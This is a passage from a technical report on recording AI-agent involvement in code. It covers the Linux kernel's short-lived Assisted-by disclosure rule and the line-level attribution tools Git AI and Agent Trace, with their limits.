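The author field would name Nora, and the committer field would name Tom. If Nora had signed her commit, the signature wouldn't reach the kernel's history, because Tom creates a new commit from her email. Only the Assisted-by line would show that an agent helped.

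The policy said only that contributions "should" include the line. On 30 March, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote in *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* (2026) that the project now required disclosure. He added a paragraph to the main guide for contributors saying that anyone who used "any sort of advanced coding tool" needed to acknowledge it, and that leaving out the tag could "impede the acceptance" of their work. The paragraph appears in a later patch copied by syzbot, an automated testing service.

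### What a script could check

Kernel contributors can run a script called `checkpatch.pl` to look for mistakes in a patch before they send it. In March, Levin proposed a test for the new trailer in *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag* (2026). It produces a warning unless the value starts with two pieces of text joined by a colon:

| What the message contains | Result of the test |
|---|---|
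| `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus` | No warning |
| `Assisted-by: Nobody:nothing` | No warning |
| `Assisted-by: Claude` | Warning |
| No Assisted-by line | No warning |

An agent could have written all four patches. A stricter script could require a disclosure line in every patch, but it could not verify what the contributor put there. For instance, an agent that copied the documentation's example would produce a correctly formatted line crediting Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, whichever model it was using.

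### The July discussion

On 1 July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed a shorter line, `Assisted-by: LLM` (large language model), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026). He argued that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and gave the project little information. The short form would still alert reviewers who wanted to check generated code more carefully.

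Brauner also asked why the project wanted the model names. Mark Brown (2026) recalled that maintainers were supposed to use them when assessing patches, but he doubted that the tools caused the differences they were seeing and thought the users' skill was a more likely cause.

The next day, Jeff Layton of Red Hat proposed removing the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had a clear use for the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, replied to the first point that they should get people to follow the requirement. Stoakes (2026) quotes the exchange.

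Vlastimil Babka thought that was impossible. According to another message from Stoakes, he pointed out that a contributor can deny using AI, and that even when a patch has many signs of it, "there is no definite proof". The maintainer of open-tv had the same problem.

David Hildenbrand (2026) found that even an honest tag didn't help him much as a reviewer. He could tell from the tag that a contributor had used a language model, but not whether it had written the whole patch or only suggested a test. If there was no tag, he couldn't tell whether or how the contributor had used a model.

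Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) had a possible answer. He had taught an agent to record what it did in lines such as `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, where "codegen" means code generation. He didn't ask the project to include this format in Layton's patch. Another message in the discussion of the patch suggested using a comment instead, as in `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases`.

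Corbet is sometimes credited with the "LLM" proposal because he reposted Brauner's patch on 22 July to see whether there was a consensus. In the same message, he mentioned that at least one maintainer had been deleting Assisted-by lines before applying patches. A commit without the line could therefore come from someone who had disclosed their use of AI. The mailing list's public archive should still have the email in which the patch was submitted, so an investigator can compare it with the commit.

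By early September, a copy of the documentation in a developer's kernel tree contained Brauner's short form, with no description of what the model did.

### The decision to drop the tag

The short form didn't last long. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which relies largely on reporting by the news site LWN, describes a meeting in Prague on 8 October where about 30 maintainers agreed to drop the Assisted-by tag. Levin posted a patch to remove it the next day.

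Some contributors had never read the rule, and others had kept quiet about using AI, partly because they feared a backlash. Few maintainers were asking about it. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it.

Laurent Pinchart, who wanted a replacement, argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it. He also worried that without one, contributors would object when a maintainer asked about AI. Torvalds replied that the kernel project shouldn't make rules against particular tools. "I expect people to understand what they are doing," he wrote. That standard applies to the person responsible for a patch and doesn't cover who or what wrote the lines.

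Press reports differed on whether the decision was final. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported on 15 October that the maintainers had decided. A day later, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still called it a proposal. By 5 November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer called for the tag. It still bars agents from signing off and makes the human submitter responsible.

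How much an investigator can learn from a disclosure depends on which form the contributor used:

| Form | What an honest line shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model named (from February 2026) | Which tool and model the contributor used | What the tool did |
| `LLM` (in the documentation by early September) | That the contributor used a language model | Which one, and what it did |
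| `LLM [design, codegen, tests]` (suggested only) | The kinds of work the model did | Which model, and which lines |
| No tag requested (by early November) | Nothing, unless the contributor adds a note voluntarily | All of the above |

If researchers found that one model often made a particular mistake with memory, maintainers could search for the model's name and check those commits first, even long after they were merged. They couldn't do this with the short form, but Ryabitsev's version would help more with authorship. A line that listed only `[tests]` would suggest that Nora wrote the driver code herself, whereas Claude Code's default trailer doesn't show which parts of a change had AI help.

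While the rule was in force, a missing tag from a contributor who usually disclosed AI help was some evidence that they hadn't used AI for that commit. That inference doesn't work for commits made after the rule was dropped, because the contributor may have stopped adding the tag.

The maintainers in Prague suggested that contributors use the cover letter, an email that introduces a series of patches, to explain how they made a patch. A cover letter has room for a fuller explanation, but it doesn't become part of the individual commits. Unless a maintainer copies the text into a merge commit, an investigator has to find it in the mailing list's archive.

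Torvalds gave a fuller explanation that same week. LinuxStans reports that he described a series of patches for reading files as work done with Claude Code under his direction, covering the code, test programs, review and first draft of the text. A reader learns far more from this than from `Assisted-by: LLM`, but a program would have trouble counting such descriptions because everyone words them differently.

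### How many commits carried the tag

LWN found 31 commits with an Assisted-by tag in Linux 7.0, released in April. Of the more than 12,000 changes waiting for later inclusion, another 105 had the tag, which is under 1%. LWN had already noticed that many contributors were leaving the tag out.

The share was much higher by October. LinuxStans gives LWN's count for the development of Linux 7.3, up to the seventh test version: 1,884 of 18,533 commits, or 10.2%, excluding merges. Anyone with a copy of the kernel's history can make a similar count:

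```
git rev-list --count --no-merges -i \
  --grep='^assisted-by:' v7.2..v7.3-rc7
```

Part of the increase in these figures may come from more people knowing about the rule, because Corbet's addition to the main guide came after most of the work on 7.0. The figures therefore don't show how quickly AI use grew.

The 10.2% does put an upper limit on recall. If every tag was correct and half of the 18,533 commits had AI help, the tag would identify about 20% of the AI-assisted commits. At the Prague meeting, the maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If 90% of commits had such help, recall would be about 11%. But contributors who use a model for some patches may write others by hand, so the share of commits with AI help may be lower than 90% even if Airlie's guess is right.

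The tagged commits are also unlikely to be typical of AI-assisted work in the kernel. They come from people who knew the rule and were willing to disclose using AI, so they may underrepresent newcomers and people who feared criticism. A study that used them to measure the quality of AI-assisted code would mostly be measuring the work of careful contributors.

Precision is probably much better, because people have little reason to claim AI help they didn't have. But "assisted" covers more than agent-written code, and the guide's wording about advanced coding tools could have led someone to tag a patch made only with Coccinelle. So even a tag added in good faith is weak evidence that an agent wrote most of a commit.

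One participant in the July discussion proposed teaching Sashiko, the kernel's automated reviewer, to spot AI-written patches, and thought this would be more reliable than asking contributors to disclose them. The participant thought careless AI patches were easy to recognize by their florid descriptions and useless comments. That may be true of the worst ones, but the detectors described earlier flagged more human commits than agent commits. They also relied heavily on message length, and kernel developers often write long messages. Hackaday reports that some maintainers have a budget for using Meta's models to create and edit commit messages, so the text of a message may not come from the contributor.

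At the meeting, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a `Not-assisted-by` tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time on. The tag would also depend on honesty, but a contributor who wanted to hide an agent's work would have to make a false statement, whereas under the old rule they only had to leave out a line.

### Whether to call a tool a co-author

The kernel project could have used the Co-authored-by trailer, as Claude Code does by default. The main argument for that trailer is that hosting sites such as GitHub already display co-authors, so readers see the tool's name without opening the full message. This matters less to the kernel project, which reviews its patches by email.

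The main objection to calling an agent an author is that authorship implies responsibility. According to the kernel's contributor guide, as it appears in Gilbert's *docs: submitting-patches: (AI?) Tool disclosure tag* (2025), the first Signed-off-by line identifies the primary author. An agent can't add that line, so calling it an author would conflict with the project's rules.

Gilbert had proposed another trailer, `Generated-by`, for patches in which a tool produced a substantial part of the code or text, and he wanted contributors to include the prompt where possible. This would have been more useful to an investigator than `Assisted-by`, since it excluded minor help and the prompt would show what somebody asked for. It would also have been more work for contributors, many of whom left out even the simpler tag.

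Brauner's and Layton's complaint about advertising applies to any trailer that names a product, whether it is Co-authored-by or Assisted-by. Replacing the product's name with "LLM" solves the problem. Another proposal in the July discussion was to describe AI use only in the cover letter. That would avoid both the advertising and the question of authorship, but the commits wouldn't record the AI use.

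The Apache Software Foundation's unofficial draft lets each project choose. Its standard advice is to name the human as author even if an AI tool drafted a function, provided that the person selected, edited, reviewed and integrated the code. It cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court decision from March 2025, in support. Contributors can then record the tool in one of several ways:

- a Co-authored-by line
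- a proposed `ai-assisted-by` line, which doesn't imply that the tool is an author
- an `Apache-ai` tag, if AI played a significant role

None of these is mandatory, so an investigator should search an Apache project for all three. The kernel search above would miss `ai-assisted-by` because it matches "assisted-by" only at the start of a line.

A separate trailer for tools makes such searches less likely to count people by mistake, whether or not a tool deserves to be called an author. Co-authored-by can name a person or a program, which is why a count of AI-assisted security fixes included human contributors called Devin. A name in an Assisted-by line should normally belong to a tool.

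### An unmarked patch in Linux 6.15

SoylentNews, quoting Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, reports that before the policy existed, Levin submitted a patch to Linux 6.15 that a language model had written entirely, including the description. He didn't disclose this at the time. The code worked, and other developers reviewed and tested it, but it slowed part of the kernel.

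The model's role became public only later, but anyone investigating the slowdown could find Levin's name in the history and ask him about the patch. His sign-off showed that he was responsible for it, just as it would have if he had written every line himself.

Torvalds acknowledged that the patch hadn't received a proper review, partly because nobody had labelled it as AI-generated. A tag might have made reviewers more careful, though Levin would have had to add it. Under the current policy, he would still be responsible for the patch, but the documentation wouldn't call for an Assisted-by line.

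## Git AI and Agent Trace: recording which lines an agent wrote

Like the kernel's Assisted-by tag, co-author trailers and bot accounts apply to a whole commit, so they don't show who wrote a particular line. Suppose an agent wrote 300 of the 400 lines in a squashed commit, and its trailer survived the merge. An engineer who traces a bug to one of the 400 lines can't tell from the trailer whether the agent wrote it. `git blame` doesn't help, since it shows only the commit and its author.

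Git AI and Agent Trace are both meant to record which lines an agent wrote. The recording happens when the agent edits the file, because a program can still compare the file before and after the edit. Git AI is a program that stores these records in the repository. Agent Trace is a format for such records, and its users decide how to store them.

### How Git AI learns about an edit

Aidan Cunniffe and Sasha Varlamov started Git AI in July 2025 to find out how much agent-written code survived into finished software, according to the project's *About Us*. The Cursor and Claude Code dashboards counted the lines each tool inserted, but Cunniffe found that these totals never came close to GitHub's count of his lines over the same period.

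Git AI relies on hooks in the coding agents, which are commands that an agent runs before and after it uses a tool. They are separate from Git's own hooks. Git AI's announcement of version 1.0, from November 2025, explains the sequence. If Nora asks Claude Code for a new function, it goes like this:

1. Before the agent edits a file, a hook saves a checkpoint, which is a small local snapshot. Git AI attributes any changes since the previous checkpoint to a human.
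2. The agent edits the file.
3. A second hook runs `git ai checkpoint`, which attributes the new changes to the agent.
4. When Nora commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into an authorship log and attaches it to the commit.

Until the commit, the checkpoints stay in the `.git/ai` folder on Nora's machine. Attribution doesn't depend on who runs `git commit`. If Claude Code writes the function and Nora commits it, Claude Code adds no trailer, but Git AI should still attribute the lines to the agent. It should also attribute code Nora writes to her, even if Claude Code commits it.

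The authorship log is a Git note. Notes are pieces of text that Git links to a commit without changing the commit itself, so its ID and signature stay the same. Git AI keeps its notes under the reference `refs/notes/ai`, and `git log --show-notes=ai` prints them. The first lines of Nora's note might look like this (an invented example):

```
billing/discounts.py
  session_1 1-10
```

Below this, the note lists each session's agent, model and human author, and links to the full conversation. The conversation is stored outside Git, possibly on Nora's laptop, in Git AI's cloud or on her employer's servers.

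Nora's colleagues can read the result line by line with `git ai blame`. The command first runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed each line and the line's number in that commit. It then looks up that number in the commit's note. If the note attributes the line to an agent, the output shows the agent's name instead of Nora's. According to Git AI's *AI Blame*, a more detailed output also shows the model, the person who ran the session and the number of the agent's lines that a human overrode.

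### Rebases, squashes and renamed files

A note belongs to one commit ID. A rebase gives every commit a new ID, so the notes would normally stay attached to the old commits. Copying them to the new commits might not be enough, because resolving a conflict can move or change lines.

Git AI rebuilds the notes instead. According to its announcement, the program saves the attributions from the end of the original branch, then goes through the new commits in order, matching each commit's changed lines to the saved attributions and writing a new note. For a local squash, it merges the attributions from all the old commits into one note. The current documentation says the notes are usually ready within a tenth of a second.

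GitHub's merge button is harder to cover because the merge happens on GitHub's servers, not on a machine with Git AI installed. According to Git AI's table of capabilities, a squash or rebase on a hosting site preserves the attributions only if the team uses Git AI's paid version or its free automated workflows. Under Git AI's setup instructions, teams add those workflows to each repository they want to monitor. A team that skips this step could have complete notes on every side branch but none on the squashed commits of its main branch.

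Git AI also doesn't follow files renamed with `git mv` or track bulk rewrites of the history with `git filter-branch` or `git filter-repo`. If a company used `git filter-repo` to remove a leaked password from old commits, for instance, the new commits would have no attributions, although the agent's code in them would be unchanged.

Older Git AI notes could credit a person with an agent's work because they may predate fixes for two problems. An earlier version of the documentation warned that a code formatter could cause an agent's lines to be recorded as human, and that copying an agent's code elsewhere lost the attribution. The 1.0 announcement lists copying as solved, and the current table lists formatters as handled.

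### What an Agent Trace record contains

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) came out in January as version 0.1.0, a draft open to comments. It defines a "trace record" with these fields:

| Field | Contents | Required |
|---|---|---|
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | The version of the format, a unique identifier and the time of recording | Yes |
| `files` | The path of each file and the conversations that contributed to it | Yes |
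| `vcs` | The version-control system and a revision, such as a Git commit ID | No |
| `tool` | The name and version of the program that made the record | No |
| `metadata` | Anything else a company wants to add | No |

The unit of attribution is a range of lines. Each range belongs to a conversation and has a first and last line number. It can have a hash of its contents, which could help a program find the code after it moves. The contributor is `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`, where `mixed` covers agent output that a person edited and human code that an AI system edited. For AI contributions, the record can name the model.

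A conversation can have a `url` field that links to the exchange that produced the code, and further links to a session or a single prompt. The link is like the Agent-Logs-Url trailer in Copilot's commits, except that it applies to particular lines. It is optional, and the format doesn't require anyone to keep the conversation available.

To find out who wrote a line, a reader runs `git blame`, looks up the trace record for the commit it returns, and finds the range that contains the line. `git ai blame` uses the same method.

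According to Cursor, Agent Trace isn't meant to track legal ownership or copyright, so an `ai` label has no bearing on whether Nora's employer owns the function. It also isn't meant to identify the training data behind a model's output, judge code quality or require a particular interface.

The draft's example of a minimal valid record has no commit ID, so the record's line numbers can't be tied to any version of the file. The formal schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as "1.0", so the draft's own examples, which use "0.1.0", would fail validation.

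A trace record that contains a commit's ID can't be a file in that commit, because the ID depends on the commit's files. A tool has to store the record elsewhere, such as in a Git note or a later commit. Cursor suggests local files, Git notes or a database, but doesn't choose between them.

### Ten lines, three changes and a squash

Claude Code creates `billing/discounts.py` with a ten-line function and commits it under Nora's name as `a61f3c8`. Nora then rewrites lines 4 to 6 by hand, without adding or removing any lines, and commits the result as `e07b925`. She opens a pull request, and Tom squashes it on GitHub into one new commit, `c93d410`, with Nora as author.

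| Method | Before the squash | After the squash |
|---|---|---|
| `git blame` | Nora on all ten lines, from two commits | Nora on all ten lines, from one commit |
| Git AI, with the automated workflow | Claude Code on seven lines, Nora on three | Claude Code on seven lines, Nora on three |
| Git AI, without the workflow | Claude Code on seven lines, Nora on three | Probably Nora on all ten lines |
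| Agent Trace | AI on seven lines; the other three depend on the tool | Undefined |

The table's two Git AI rows apply if Nora has Git AI installed, and the last row applies if some tool wrote a trace record for the agent's commit.

In the best case, Git AI's automated workflow would give the engineer the answer they want by attaching a note to `c93d410` that attributes lines 1–3 and 7–10 to the agent's session. Without the workflow, the new commit would have no note, and `git ai blame` would presumably report the ordinary author.

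Even in the best case, Git AI's documentation doesn't say how much of a line a person must change before it counts as theirs. If Nora had only corrected a number on line 5, a comparison of whole lines would attribute the entire line to her. That would be right for a bug in the number, but it would wrongly blame her if the agent had made a mistake elsewhere on the line.

Under Agent Trace, the record for the agent's commit might contain this (also invented):

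```
"vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "a61f3c8..." },
"files": [{
  "path": "billing/discounts.py",
  "conversations": [{
    "url": "https://example.com/conversations/412",
    "contributor": { "type": "ai" },
    "ranges": [{ "start_line": 1, "end_line": 10 }]
  }]
}]
```

Before the squash, `git blame` traces seven lines to `a61f3c8` and the other three to `e07b925`. The record attributes the seven lines to AI. A tool could have recorded Nora's edit in `e07b925` as `human` or `mixed`, or written no record.

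After the squash, `git blame` returns `c93d410` for every line, but the records refer to the two old commits, so the lookup finds nothing unless a tool writes a new record. Cursor says only that it expects implementations to handle rebases and merges differently. A hash of the original ten lines wouldn't help much, because it no longer matches once Nora has changed three of them.

Two tools could also follow the format and still describe the squashed function differently. One might split it into three ranges and mark Nora's lines `human`. The other might mark all ten lines `mixed`, which is true of the function as a whole but no more useful to the engineer than a trailer.

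### Signatures, clones and later edits

Nora's commit signature doesn't cover the Git AI note, because the note is not part of the commit. She could run this command and delete the line about the agent's session:

```
git notes --ref=ai edit a61f3c8
```

Neither the commit's ID nor its signature would change, whereas removing a trailer from a published commit would give it a new ID.

Git AI's explanation of its notes doesn't mention signing them. Agent Trace has no signature field, though a tool could add one under `metadata`. The content hash can't replace a signature, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new hash.

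On a shared repository, anyone who can push to `refs/notes/ai` can change its notes. That can include people who can't push directly to the main branch, since branch rules don't normally apply to notes. Git keeps a history of the notes, which `git log -p refs/notes/ai` displays. An investigator could find the deleted line there, unless somebody had replaced that history as well.

An ordinary `git clone` doesn't download notes. Git AI sends and fetches them along with the commits on machines where it is installed, but anyone else has to ask for them:

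```
git fetch origin refs/notes/ai:refs/notes/ai
```

An unrelated program, also called *git ai*, uses the same reference and has team members run the same command after cloning. A note there may therefore not come from Git AI, so its format is worth checking first.

Some companies' notes may not be in the repository at all, because Git AI recommends that large teams move to its hosted store. When hundreds of developers write to the same notes reference, their updates can conflict. Notes can also be missing for changes made in a fork. A contributor's notes would normally go to their own fork, and merging their pull request brings over the commits but not the notes.

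Whether outsiders can get Agent Trace records and detect changes to them depends on where the tool stores them. If a tool keeps them in a local database, cloning the repository doesn't copy them, and the database's owner can edit them. If a tool committed them to the repository as ordinary files, every clone would include them, and later commits would show any changes.

The linked conversation is the best check on either kind of record if a company, not the developer, holds it. If Cursor's servers have a log of the agent writing lines 1 to 10, an edited note that credits those lines to Nora is clearly wrong. A log kept only on her laptop is weaker evidence because she could change or delete it too.

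### When a contributor hasn't installed the tool

Git AI needs no per-repository setup, but every developer has to install it. Suppose agents write 1,000 lines for Nora's team in a month, 800 of them on machines with Git AI. Even if the program tracks those 800 perfectly, its recall is 80%. The other 200 appear under their developers' names, exactly like handwritten code.

Missing notes can also affect code that Git AI recorded correctly. If Tom reindented Nora's new function on a machine without Git AI, his commit would have no note, and `git ai blame` would name him as the author of Claude Code's lines. As with line 88, adding `-w` should fix this, since the command accepts the same options as `git blame`.

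An investigator may be able to tell commits without agent work from commits made without Git AI. By its own description, Git AI attaches attribution to every commit. If that includes commits made without an agent, a missing note suggests that the author didn't have Git AI, that a merge lost the note or that nobody has fetched it. A note that lists no agent lines would be better evidence of human work.

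It still wouldn't be proof, because Git AI counts a change as human unless an agent's hook reports it. If Nora pastes a function from a chatbot in her browser, no hook runs, and Git AI would probably record the function as hers. The same would happen with an agent that Git AI doesn't support. Version 1.0 covered only Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot in VS Code, while the current version supports twelve local agents, including Codex, and four that run in the cloud. A developer can also disable the hooks to hide an agent's work.

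Git AI's "human" label therefore has the same weakness as the one in the detector studies. Agent Trace handles this better in principle, because its format allows, but doesn't require, a tool to label a change `unknown` when it has no record of who made it.

A person's lines are probably attributed to the agent less often than the reverse. If Nora saves her own edit while the agent is running a long command, the checkpoint after the command could attribute her lines to the agent. Git AI warns that it may miss files an agent creates with shell commands run from outside the repository's main folder.

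### Claims about accuracy

Git AI's developers call its results "the most accurate attribution possible" because agents report the lines they wrote, so the program never has to infer authorship from the style of the code. This is a real advantage over the detectors described earlier, but the developers base their accuracy claim on the design alone. They give no error rate and cite no outside test.

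Some of Git AI's claims go further than its documentation supports. One is that it moves and merges attributions "so nothing is lost", but the table just below that claim shows that renamed files lose theirs. The project's home page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, shows a dashboard that attributes 78% of production code to agents. The page doesn't name a project behind that number, so the number is better read as an illustration of the product than as a finding.

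An independent test of Git AI would need coding sessions in which outside observers recorded who wrote each line, for example on video. The testers could then rebase, squash and reformat the code and compare Git AI's attribution of every line with the recording. They would have to report commits from machines without Git AI separately, because a tool can be almost perfect on the edits it tracks and still miss much of a team's agent work.

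Agent Trace doesn't guarantee accuracy, since it only defines a format for recording what another program has determined about who wrote each line. One example in the draft includes `"confidence": 0.95`, but the draft doesn't define what that number measures or how a tool should calculate it.

### OpenAI's purchase and support for Agent Trace

Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a summary of an article in The New Stack, reported on 13 September that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders. It also says OpenAI "acquired" them, and Git AI's website now describes the project as part of OpenAI. The price and exact date of the deal are unclear.

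The founders joined the Codex team. According to Four Signals, they will build tools that give companies data on how well agents perform and whether the money spent on them produces useful code. The command-line program is still free and open source and supports competing agents such as Claude Code and Cursor.

The deal could help investigators, because Codex leaves fewer markers than any other major agent. If OpenAI built Git AI into Codex and turned it on by default, much of Codex's work would be identifiable line by line, but the reported plans don't go that far. Outside testing of Git AI's accuracy is also more important now that OpenAI owns it, because companies may use it to compare Codex with its rivals.

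It is uncertain how many products had adopted Agent Trace by late 2026. Cursor provides a sample implementation that works with Cursor or Claude Code, and says that other agents could follow the same pattern. Teams can use the sample to produce trace records with those two agents, but it isn't evidence that either agent produces them by default. An investigator should therefore ask the team whether it kept any records, and where, before drawing conclusions from their absence from the repository.
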